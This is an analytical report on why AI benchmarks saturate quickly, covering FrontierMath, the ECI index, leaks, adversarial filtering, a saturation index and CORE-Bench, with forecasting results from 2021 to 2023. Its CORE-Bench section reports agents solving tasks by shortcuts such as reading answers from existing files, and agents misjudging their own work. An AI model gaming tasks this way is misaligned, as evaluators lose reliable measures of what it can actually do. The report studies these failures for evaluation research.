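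SWE-Bench Pro, the successor OpenAI recommended, had an even shorter history. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If every broken task were unsolvable, no honest score could exceed about 70%. Models scored higher than that, which is possible because some of the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

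### FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote new problems with computer-checkable answers for Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. Experts invited to comment were widely quoted. AI World, a news site, reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years". Igor Pak of UCLA expected some problems to fall within five or ten years and others perhaps not for fifty.

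Tao's remark was about the hardest problems, so a rising average does not directly refute it. The organisers hoped the whole set would stay difficult. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Yang-Hui He, who later wrote problems for the benchmark, recalls a feeling at the launch that it would be "safe for years" and that models would not exceed 5%. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 9% in Epoch AI's runs. GPT-5 reached 25% in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

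By then Epoch AI had added a harder set of problems, the fourth tier. According to Scientific American, the project's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, turned to this tier after finding in April 2025 that o4-mini could solve about a fifth of the existing questions. Thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley that May to write problems that would occupy a professional. Epoch AI described the resulting 50 problems as short research projects, some of them "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades".

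The first results seemed to bear this out. Two sample problems had been made public, which left 48 for testing. Of these, o4-mini solved three and Grok 4 solved one, though Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that connection errors affected eight of Grok 4's attempts. The record then rose to 19% with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro. In May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% for a system of cooperating AI agents. That system could make unlimited calls to its models, whereas Epoch AI's standard test stops a model after a million tokens (short pieces of text), so its score is not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

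On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the whole benchmark with a second version. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. On the old version, a system that solved all 31 sound problems and none of the other 19 would have scored 62%. The maximum achievable score may have been higher, since not every error makes the official answer wrong. Still, the 48% scored in May was probably much closer to the maximum than it looked.

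On the new version, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% (40 of the 41 private problems) for GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 48% in May to 97.6% in September reflects both better models and a repaired test, and separating the two effects would require running the May system on version 2. Sol and Astra can be compared directly because both were tested on version 2, where Sol failed seven problems and Astra only one.

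OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version, with their solutions, which could give its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI checked whether this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro and found no sign that it did. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it had never received. The samples are small and the check covers only one earlier model, but a leak should have produced the opposite pattern.

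Epoch AI said only that some problems might last decades, which could still be true because Astra missed one. But the statement was no help in predicting how long the benchmark would be useful, since the set went from 6% to nearly solved in fourteen months. He draws a much broader conclusion, that AI can now solve about 90% of well-defined research problems in any branch of mathematics. Tier 4 is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because every problem in it had to have an exact answer that a computer could check, which excludes questions where the goal is a proof.

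### What is still unsolved in late 2026

Epoch AI's next benchmark drops the requirement that anyone know the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to settle. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the early set. By autumn 2026, He reports, the collection had grown to 49 problems and ten had fallen, five to AI alone and five to people working with AI. Referees had graded the problems by importance in advance:

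| Grade | Posed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

Such a test has no known ceiling. The next model may be able to solve some of the 39 remaining problems, while others may remain unsolved for a century.

Several benchmarks of practical work are also far from solved. The scores below come from OpenAI's September comparison, so newer models may have scored higher since. The last column lists the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

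| Benchmark | Field | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench Pro | science | 37.1% | 32.3% |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| ExploitGym | cybersecurity | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | coding | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| LifeSciBench | science | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | health | 63.4% | 60.5% |

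A low score today is a poor sign that a benchmark will last. Astra's score on AutomationBench was nearly the lowest in this group, but it had more than doubled from one model to the next. Astra scored higher on LifeSciBench, where scores barely changed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, fell within months of release, although ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with software suited to OpenAI's models and only 62.7% with the standard version.

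New tasks of the same kind can also make a seemingly saturated benchmark difficult again. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a version using flaws from the previous three months, partly because the older ones might have been in the models' training data. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% on the original to 5.5%.

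## Why do new benchmarks saturate so quickly?

New benchmarks saturate quickly mainly because AI systems improve fast and become able to do many of a benchmark's tasks at about the same time. Scores also rise for reasons that have less to do with ability, such as leaked answers. A simple formula helps estimate how much each cause matters.

### The S-curve

Suppose that one number, C, measures a system's general ability, and that another, D, measures a benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The expected score is then

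score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. As ability rises, the score follows an S-curve that is nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to 100%. The steepness, a, is greater when the tasks vary less in difficulty, because a system that can solve one will soon solve most of the others.

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and it turns the curve into a straight line:

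logit(score) = a(C − D).

The logit of 10% is −2.20 and that of 90% is +2.20, so going from 10% to 90% takes a rise in ability of 4.39/a. If ability rises by r per year, this takes 4.39/(a r) years.

Epoch AI reports that the record on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of ability, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a value for r. With an illustrative value of a = 0.2, scores on a benchmark rise from 10% to 90% over 22 ECI points, or about 19 months. At half that rate of progress, it would take about three years.

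The next table follows three imaginary benchmarks that all start at 2%.

| Months after release | a = 0.2, 14 points a year | a = 0.2, 7 points a year | a = 0.08, 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| 12 | 25% | 8% | 6% |
| 18 | 58% | 14% | 10% |
| 24 | 85% | 25% | 16% |
| 30 | 96% | 40% | 25% |

On the first benchmark, the score gains 6 percentage points in the first half-year and 33 in the third, although ability rises at a constant rate. After thirty months the score is 96%, whereas extending the first half-year's gain in a straight line would predict about 30%. The benchmark would also have reached 90% about 15 months sooner if it had started at 40%.

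These times depend only on the product of a and r, so we can't tell from one benchmark's scores whether it saturated because ability rose quickly or because its tasks were close together in difficulty. Telling the two apart requires results from other benchmarks.

### How Epoch AI measures ability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but because those tests overlapped, the method can put them all on one scale.

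Two imaginary tests, Easy and Hard, both have a = 0.2. System X has an ability of 130 and scores 50% on Easy, so Easy's difficulty is 130. System Y scores 90% on Easy, so its ability is 11 points higher, at 141. Y also scores 25% on Hard, so Hard's difficulty is 146.5. System Z has never taken Easy but scores 75% on Hard, so its ability is 152. X and Z can therefore be compared even though they have no test in common.

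The real calculation also has to find the slope, a, for each benchmark. If two systems score far apart on most tests but get similar mid-range scores on one, that test has a shallow slope. Ho and colleagues' program adjusts every C, D and a together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force ability to rise over time.

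The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

We can roughly check the formula against GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an index score of 130, scored 54% on it, and Gemini 3 Pro, with an index score of 153, scored 91.9%. A curve through these two results has a slope of about 0.10. It predicts 80% for o1 and 86% for Grok 4, which scored about 77% and 87%. These predictions are close for such a crude model, but Epoch AI uses GPQA results to compute the index, and interpolating between known results is easier than forecasting.

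A single number can summarize a model's ability because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks and found that one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. But much of this agreement may arise because later models are better at everything. The common factor also seems to have weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, though the later group has only four models.

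Saturation also causes trouble for the index because the S-curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability. In 2026 Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) presented in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The method treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off matters. On a curve with a = 0.2, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability nearly 12 points higher than a score of 99%.

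Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems have done well on them yet. These benchmarks may therefore saturate sooner than their estimated difficulty suggests.

### Faster progress since 2024

If AI ability now rises faster than it used to, benchmarks of the same design will saturate sooner. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units on their original scale, or from about 8 to 16 points on the present one. This is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold change they had set as their threshold. However, their test also gave a false alarm 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration.

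Epoch AI then extended the index back to December 2021 and got a similar result. The index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the earliest ECI estimates are very uncertain. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later made a stricter comparison across four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked which best predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models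 rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

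The rate of 14 points a year used above comes from an update with data up to September 2026. In that update, models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, and at that rate going from 10% to 90% would take about three years and eight months with a = 0.2. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the latest result in *The Epoch Brief*, a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is above the roughly 168 expected from the September trend (90% interval roughly 164 to 174). The comparison is only approximate, because Epoch AI's scores change as it adds data and revises its method.

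These findings overlap heavily. Three of them use versions of the same index, and the measures that sped up mostly concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Many of the tests added to the index after 2024 also require long chains of reasoning. If they favour the skills that reasoning models had just gained, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tests. Progress in mathematics and programming probably did become about twice as fast, but there is little evidence about other kinds of work.

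This is consistent with the weak evidence that benchmarks have been saturating faster since 2019. Designers have responded to better systems with harder tests, and tests with lower starting scores take longer to saturate.

Ability has risen mainly because of more computing power and better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Better methods alone would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with a total rise of 0.55, though the figure for methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

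Progress is also less smooth than a yearly average implies. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham described three jumps, each of which put a whole class of tests within reach. The first came around GPT-4, for simple question-answering, the second came with reasoning models, for mathematics, and the third came when coding agents began to work reliably.

### Tasks that become solvable together

A test whose tasks are similar in difficulty saturates sooner than one whose tasks vary, even if both are equally hard on average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a, which measures how steeply scores rise with ability, is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When ability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If ability rose 14 points a year, scores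 would take almost four years to go from 10% to 90% on WeirdML and a year and a half on ARC-AGI.

The improvement in ability is real and the same size in both cases, but someone who followed only ARC-AGI would think progress had been more than twice as fast.

Tasks can also become solvable at the same time because they all depend on one skill that models had lacked. Burnham recalled that some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were completely saturated when o1 came out. GPQA scores also rose sharply then, but remained well short of saturation.

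### Questions that current models fail

Many designers use adversarial filtering, discarding questions that current models can answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, this eliminated roughly four out of five submissions.

To see what this does to a test, suppose that a system solves a question exactly when its ability exceeds the question's difficulty, and that the share of submitted questions it can solve follows an S-curve with a = 0.2. Today's best system solves 80% of the submissions, and the designers keep the other 20%. It scores zero on the finished test, simply because of how they chose the questions. A year later, ability has risen by 14 points and the best system can solve 98.5% of the original submissions. Its score on the finished test is

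(98.5 − 80) / 20 = 92.5%.

The public sees the score on the filtered test rise from zero to over 90% in a year. On the full set of submissions, the same progress would have raised the score from 80% to 98.5%. The filtered test saturates quickly because most of its questions are only slightly too hard for today's systems.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted much longer than this imaginary test, and the record score is still below 75% after 22 months. Either its experts wrote many questions that were far beyond the models of 2024, or many of the unsolved questions have faulty reference answers. A filtered test lasts longer when people submit more very hard questions.

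Chance exaggerates the first gains on a test filtered to keep questions that models got wrong. A model that gets a question right half the time will fail it on half of its single attempts, and the question may then be kept. Another model of equal ability has an even chance of answering it correctly. Designers can measure this effect by rerunning the same models on the finished test or by testing a similarly capable model that wasn't used for filtering. Running models on a random sample of the rejected questions would show how much of the later rise is real.

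AI systems also improve while developers are still building a benchmark. If the best system scores 10% on the first tasks and ability rises by 14 points a year, then with a = 0.2 the best score will be 31% after six months of development. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, had this problem. Its tasks ask an AI system to rebuild an existing program without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, had meant it to be very hard, but systems could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released.

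### Training towards a prominent benchmark

Krakauer says that AI companies optimise their models for known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can do this, and that the index may then overestimate some models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much developers do this, and most of the evidence comes from uneven results.

Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the scores predicted from its general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score above their predictions and several Claude models scored below. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into programming and Google DeepMind more into images. Later models also perform unevenly across subjects. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on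 math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but only 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

None of this proves that a company trained its model to do well on a particular test. Anthropic may have wanted a model that programs well and got a high score on SWE-bench Verified as a result. In that case the gain is real but confined to one kind of work. The gain would be less real if the model had mainly learned the benchmark's format or its question writers' habits, because the model would lose the advantage on other tasks of the same kind.

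Comparing scores with general ability also doesn't reveal when developers train towards most of the benchmarks in the index, because the index itself rises and no single score looks unusual. Detecting this requires tasks that no company had a reason to train for.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Epoch AI's test of six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could not yet automate that work. A month later, Epoch AI tried again with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard expected of an employee, although they included the two with the highest ECI scores. A record index score therefore does not guarantee useful work. The rise in the index may still be real, since a model can improve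 a great deal and still fall short of a fixed standard.

### Leaked test data

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions or answers in its training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. A score that comes from memory is not evidence that the model could solve a new problem.

Leaks are a popular explanation for rapid saturation, but the formula suggests that they usually save only a little time. Let m be the share of tasks that a model has memorised perfectly, and s the score it would get without the leak. If the leaked tasks are typical of the benchmark, the published score is

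m + (1 − m)s.

If a tenth of the tasks have leaked, the published score reaches 90% when the score without the leak would be 88.9%. With a = 0.2 and ability growing 14 points a year, the published score reaches 90% only about two weeks early. If three tenths have leaked, it reaches 90% a little under two months early and 50% about four months early. The effect is larger if the leaked tasks are among the hardest. By comparison, if ability grew 6 points a year instead of 14, the climb from 10% to 90% would take over two years longer.

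### How to separate the causes

Fresh tasks can show how much of a rise in scores reflects real improvement. Suppose an older system scores 20% on a benchmark and a newer one scores 80%. The newer system's ability, estimated from all the other benchmarks, is 7 points higher. With a = 0.2, the formula predicts a score of 50% for the newer system, so general ability explains the rise from 20% to 50%.

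Now suppose researchers write new tasks of the same kind after both systems have finished training. The older system scores 20% again, which suggests that the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones. The newer system scores 70%. The rise from 50% to 70% is then a real improvement, but only at this type of task. The remaining 10 points depend on the original questions, which the system has probably seen or practised on in some form.

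The comparison also shows the effect of filtering, as long as the new tasks are unfiltered. If the original benchmark's designers removed every question the older system could answer, that system will score well above 20% on the new set.

OpenAI's fresh version of ExploitBench comes close to such a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73 points lower on it than on the original. But recent software flaws may be harder to exploit than older ones. Testing a system whose training ended before either set of flaws became public would measure that difference in difficulty. If Sol's score fell by more than that system's did, the extra drop would be a fair estimate of how much Sol's original score depended on having seen the older flaws.

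## Which benchmarks last longer?

Benchmark designers try to make their tests last by keeping the questions secret, asking for free-form answers or having experts write the tasks. In the broadest check so far of whether such choices work, Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text benchmarks. They found less saturation among large tests and tests written by experts, but no clear effect of secrecy or answer format. However, the link with size comes partly from their formula, and their sample included very few secret tests.

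### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that AI companies published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps.

For each benchmark they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. With n test items, they estimated the standard error of the gap as

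SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

They then divided the gap by its standard error and turned the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, S = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Saturation counts as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

In May 2026, the invented Alloy benchmark had 500 questions, a best score of 94% and a fifth-best of 92%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so

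SE = √[(0.94 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 22.4] ≈ 0.076,

R = 0.02 / 0.076 ≈ 0.26, and S = exp(−0.069) ≈ 0.93.

That is very high saturation, as one would expect. Alloy's earlier scores give stranger results.

| Date | Best score | Fifth-best score | S | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 18% | 11% | 0.64 | moderate |
| July 2024 | 46% | 38% | 0.74 | high |
| February 2025 | 74% | 61% | 0.42 | moderate |
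| September 2025 | 91% | 83% | 0.53 | moderate |
| May 2026 | 94% | 92% | 0.93 | very high |

In July 2024 the best system failed more than half of the questions, yet saturation was already "high". Akhtar and colleagues' definition requires scores near the ceiling, but their formula has no term for this. They treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading system is always at the ceiling.

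The same thing happens with real benchmarks. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of varied tasks, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. The five scores they list for GPQA Diamond range from 82.9% to 87.7% and give an index of about 0.80, or 0.88 if the number of questions is corrected from 564 to 198. The record on GPQA Diamond has since risen to 96.0%, so the high index did not mean that progress had ended.

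The formula is also unusual in using √n where ordinary sampling theory uses n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had almost no uncertainty. But this gives a 500-question test the uncertainty of a test with about 22 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, a gap of 11.4 points gives an R of 1.23, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. With n instead of √n, R would be about 8.7.

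### What the 60 benchmarks show

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. That count depends heavily on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level. When they used the third-best score instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9, so the index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

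The saturated share was about 12 percentage points higher among benchmarks over five years old than among those under two, a smaller difference than one might expect. A sample of 60 benchmarks is too small to show whether the difference is real, because even with 30 in each group its standard error would be about 13 points.

The results for design features were as follows.

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
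|---|---|---|
| Test size | a few dozen to several hundred thousand items | larger tests less saturated |
| Authors | 24 by experts, 18 by crowd workers, 13 partly automatic, 5 fully synthetic | expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages |
| Access to test data | 56 public, 4 private | no clear difference |
| Answer format | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | no clear difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | no clear difference |
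| Language | 44 English only, 16 multilingual | multilingual tests less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |

How often a benchmark was cited also had little relation to saturation once Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for the benchmark's age. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated, but they were also older, and people have had more time to find faults in older benchmarks.

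Akhtar and colleagues also put all these features into one statistical model, in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index across the same 60 benchmarks it was fitted to, but a model with so many features can fit 60 cases closely without predicting a new one well.

### How far to trust the findings

The finding about test size is partly circular because the index itself depends on the number of items, n. Suppose the same systems get the same top scores on two benchmarks, but one has 100 times as many items. Its √n is ten times as large, so R² is also ten times as large. If the small benchmark has an index of 0.90, the large one has 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35, so the small one counts as very highly saturated and the large one as only moderately saturated. Larger tests do measure small differences better, so the link has some meaning,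 but it would appear even if size had no effect on how fast scores rise. A fairer check would remove n from the index before comparing large and small tests.

The evidence on secrecy is much weaker than the paper suggests. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that private test data slows saturation, on the basis of four private benchmarks. Suppose none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy. If one picked four of the 60 benchmarks at random, there would still be a 6.5% chance that none was saturated. A simple count of saturated benchmarks therefore could not have shown a benefit at the usual 5% level. (In another copy of the paper, Akhtar and colleagues count eight private benchmarks, which is still very few.)

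Expert authorship may matter mainly because experts write harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, which gives some idea of the benchmark's initial difficulty, but they did not include that score in their statistical model. Not all expert-written tests last. MATH-500, the subset on which o1 scored 94.8%, has an index of 0.92, with five models between 98.2% and 99.2%.

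In their paper, Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of a durable expert-written test. In slides about the study, they use its first version to illustrate stagnation that a new kind of model can end. If a test stays hard because every current model lacks the same skill, how long it has lasted is little help in predicting how quickly it will saturate once a model acquires that skill.

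The study also measures how saturated each benchmark is at one moment, not how long it took to saturate. A ten-year-old benchmark that saturated after nine years and a two-year-old one that saturated after six months can have the same index. Benchmarks must also appear in five company reports to be included, which excludes tests that companies quickly dropped. Finding out which features lengthen a benchmark's life would require survival curves.

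### CORE-Bench after saturation

In CORE-Bench, an AI agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce particular results. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reports that the best agent scored 60% on the easiest of three levels when the benchmark appeared. On the hardest level, which has 45 tasks, the agent gets no instructions beyond the code's README file. The benchmark's developers hoped that regular updates could slow saturation.

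Scores on this level looked low until late 2025. In October, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5. Both models ran in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built by the benchmark's makers. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 42.2% in the same scaffold, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 77.8% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to the page *Claude Code*.

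CORE-Bench lasted about fifteen months before its makers corrected some grading errors and declared it solved. Sayash Kapoor, one of them, announced this in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the leaderboard's *Insights* page dates to 3 December 2025.

Models could have made much of that last jump earlier with a better scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 28.9% in CORE-Agent but 46.7% in Claude Code. For months, the leaderboard had shown scores from a weaker scaffold, well below what models could achieve in a better one.

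Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead kept this one and asked what else it could measure. They first read the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. These faults had been hard to notice earlier because weaker agents seldom got far enough to run into them.

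Agents still scored highly after the benchmark was repaired. On the corrected version, which had 39 tasks, ten of them new, the best agent scored 100% and several others missed only one task. Agents also scored from 84% to 100% on 19 tasks drawn mostly from fields that the original had not covered, including physics and engineering. This suggests that the high scores reflect a skill that carries over to other fields. The scores are probably slightly inflated, because in the last round of checks the researchers looked only at tasks that agents had failed, then removed five and regraded one.

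Accuracy no longer separated the best agents, but other measurements still did. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both solved 97.4% of the tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each. The more accurate agents gave more consistent results, but none could accurately judge its own work. The agents passed 93% of the time, while their average stated confidence was 32%.

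Results also still depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex tool and 51.3% in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it from scratch.

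Finally, Nadgir and colleagues tested whether the agents helped people. Five researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, half of them with an agent. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 solo attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. But all five participants co-wrote the study and knew when they had help, and nobody checked the reproduced results against an independent answer. The experiment is decent evidence that the agents save time, but it provides little evidence about whether their work is correct.

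### Judging a new benchmark by its design

A benchmark with more tasks can rank the best systems for longer, but the number of tasks has little effect on when the record reaches a given score. If two tests draw their tasks from the same pool, a system's expected score is the same on both, so a forecaster has little reason to expect the record on the larger test to reach 90% later. At scores around 90%, the standard formula puts the smallest detectable gap between two systems at about 8 points with 100 tasks and 0.8 points with 10,000.

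A very small test may even reach a threshold sooner, because the record is the best of many attempts. If ten systems each have an 80% chance of solving any task, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average on a test of 1,000 tasks, and about 89% on a test of 40. Real systems solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, so luck affects their scores less, but it still pushes the record up.

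Private problems and open-ended answers are weak reasons to expect a benchmark to last. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has expert-written problems, most of them private and none multiple choice, but it went from 6% to nearly solved in fourteen months. Leaks usually bring saturation forward only a little, though secrecy is still useful because it makes a high score easier to trust.

Regular updates help only if the new tasks are harder, or if earlier scores depended on models having seen the old tasks. OpenAI's fresh version of ExploitBench met at least one of these conditions, and scores fell sharply. But agents solved nearly all of the ten new tasks in CORE-Bench, which were of the same kind as the old ones.

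Expert authorship is some evidence that a benchmark will last, mostly because it suggests that the tasks are hard. A low starting score and a wide range of task difficulty are more direct evidence.

For tests of agents, a low starting score may also reflect a poor scaffold. A forecaster should check whether anyone has tried the best models in several scaffolds, including those built by the models' developers. No single scaffold is best for every model. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solved every task of the corrected CORE-Bench, while GPT-5.4 solved only half. If all the published scores come from the benchmark makers' own scaffolds, models may already be able to score 30 points or more above the official record.

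## How well did forecasters predict benchmark scores set between 2021 and 2023?

Forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how fast scores on MATH and MMLU would rise. Some did well a year later, but by then a single AI system had raised the record on MATH sevenfold. Three forecasting exercises from these years produced checkable numbers: a contest that the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned, a tournament on Metaculus, and a larger tournament about threats to humanity that included a few questions on AI benchmarks.

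### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

In August 2021 Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. He asked what the record scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, he chose Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in video, and a version of the image set CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each gave a probability distribution over scores. The prize fund was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each question.

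| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far above what the forecasters expected and outside their 90% intervals. But both surprises came from large language models in the same few months, so they are closer to one mistake than two. Progress on altered images was slower than the forecasters expected.

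The MMLU forecast failed early. Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, so the record had passed the forecast for June 2022 within four months.

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found even this rate of progress hard to believe, and wrote that he would be impressed by a system that solved more than half the problems. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, close to the forecast for 2025. The record was 69.6% by June 2023, and Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question about the same benchmark resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

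The first miss was so large partly because of luck. Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. The forecast for June 2023 was 21%, though, which would still have been too low.

### Would a better platform have helped?

Hypermind capped the standard deviation of forecasts on some questions. Such a cap matters most when a breakthrough is possible but unlikely. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance to a score near 12% and a 10% chance to a score near 50%. That distribution has two peaks and a standard deviation of 11.4 points, so the forecaster could not enter it on a platform that accepts only a single narrow peak.

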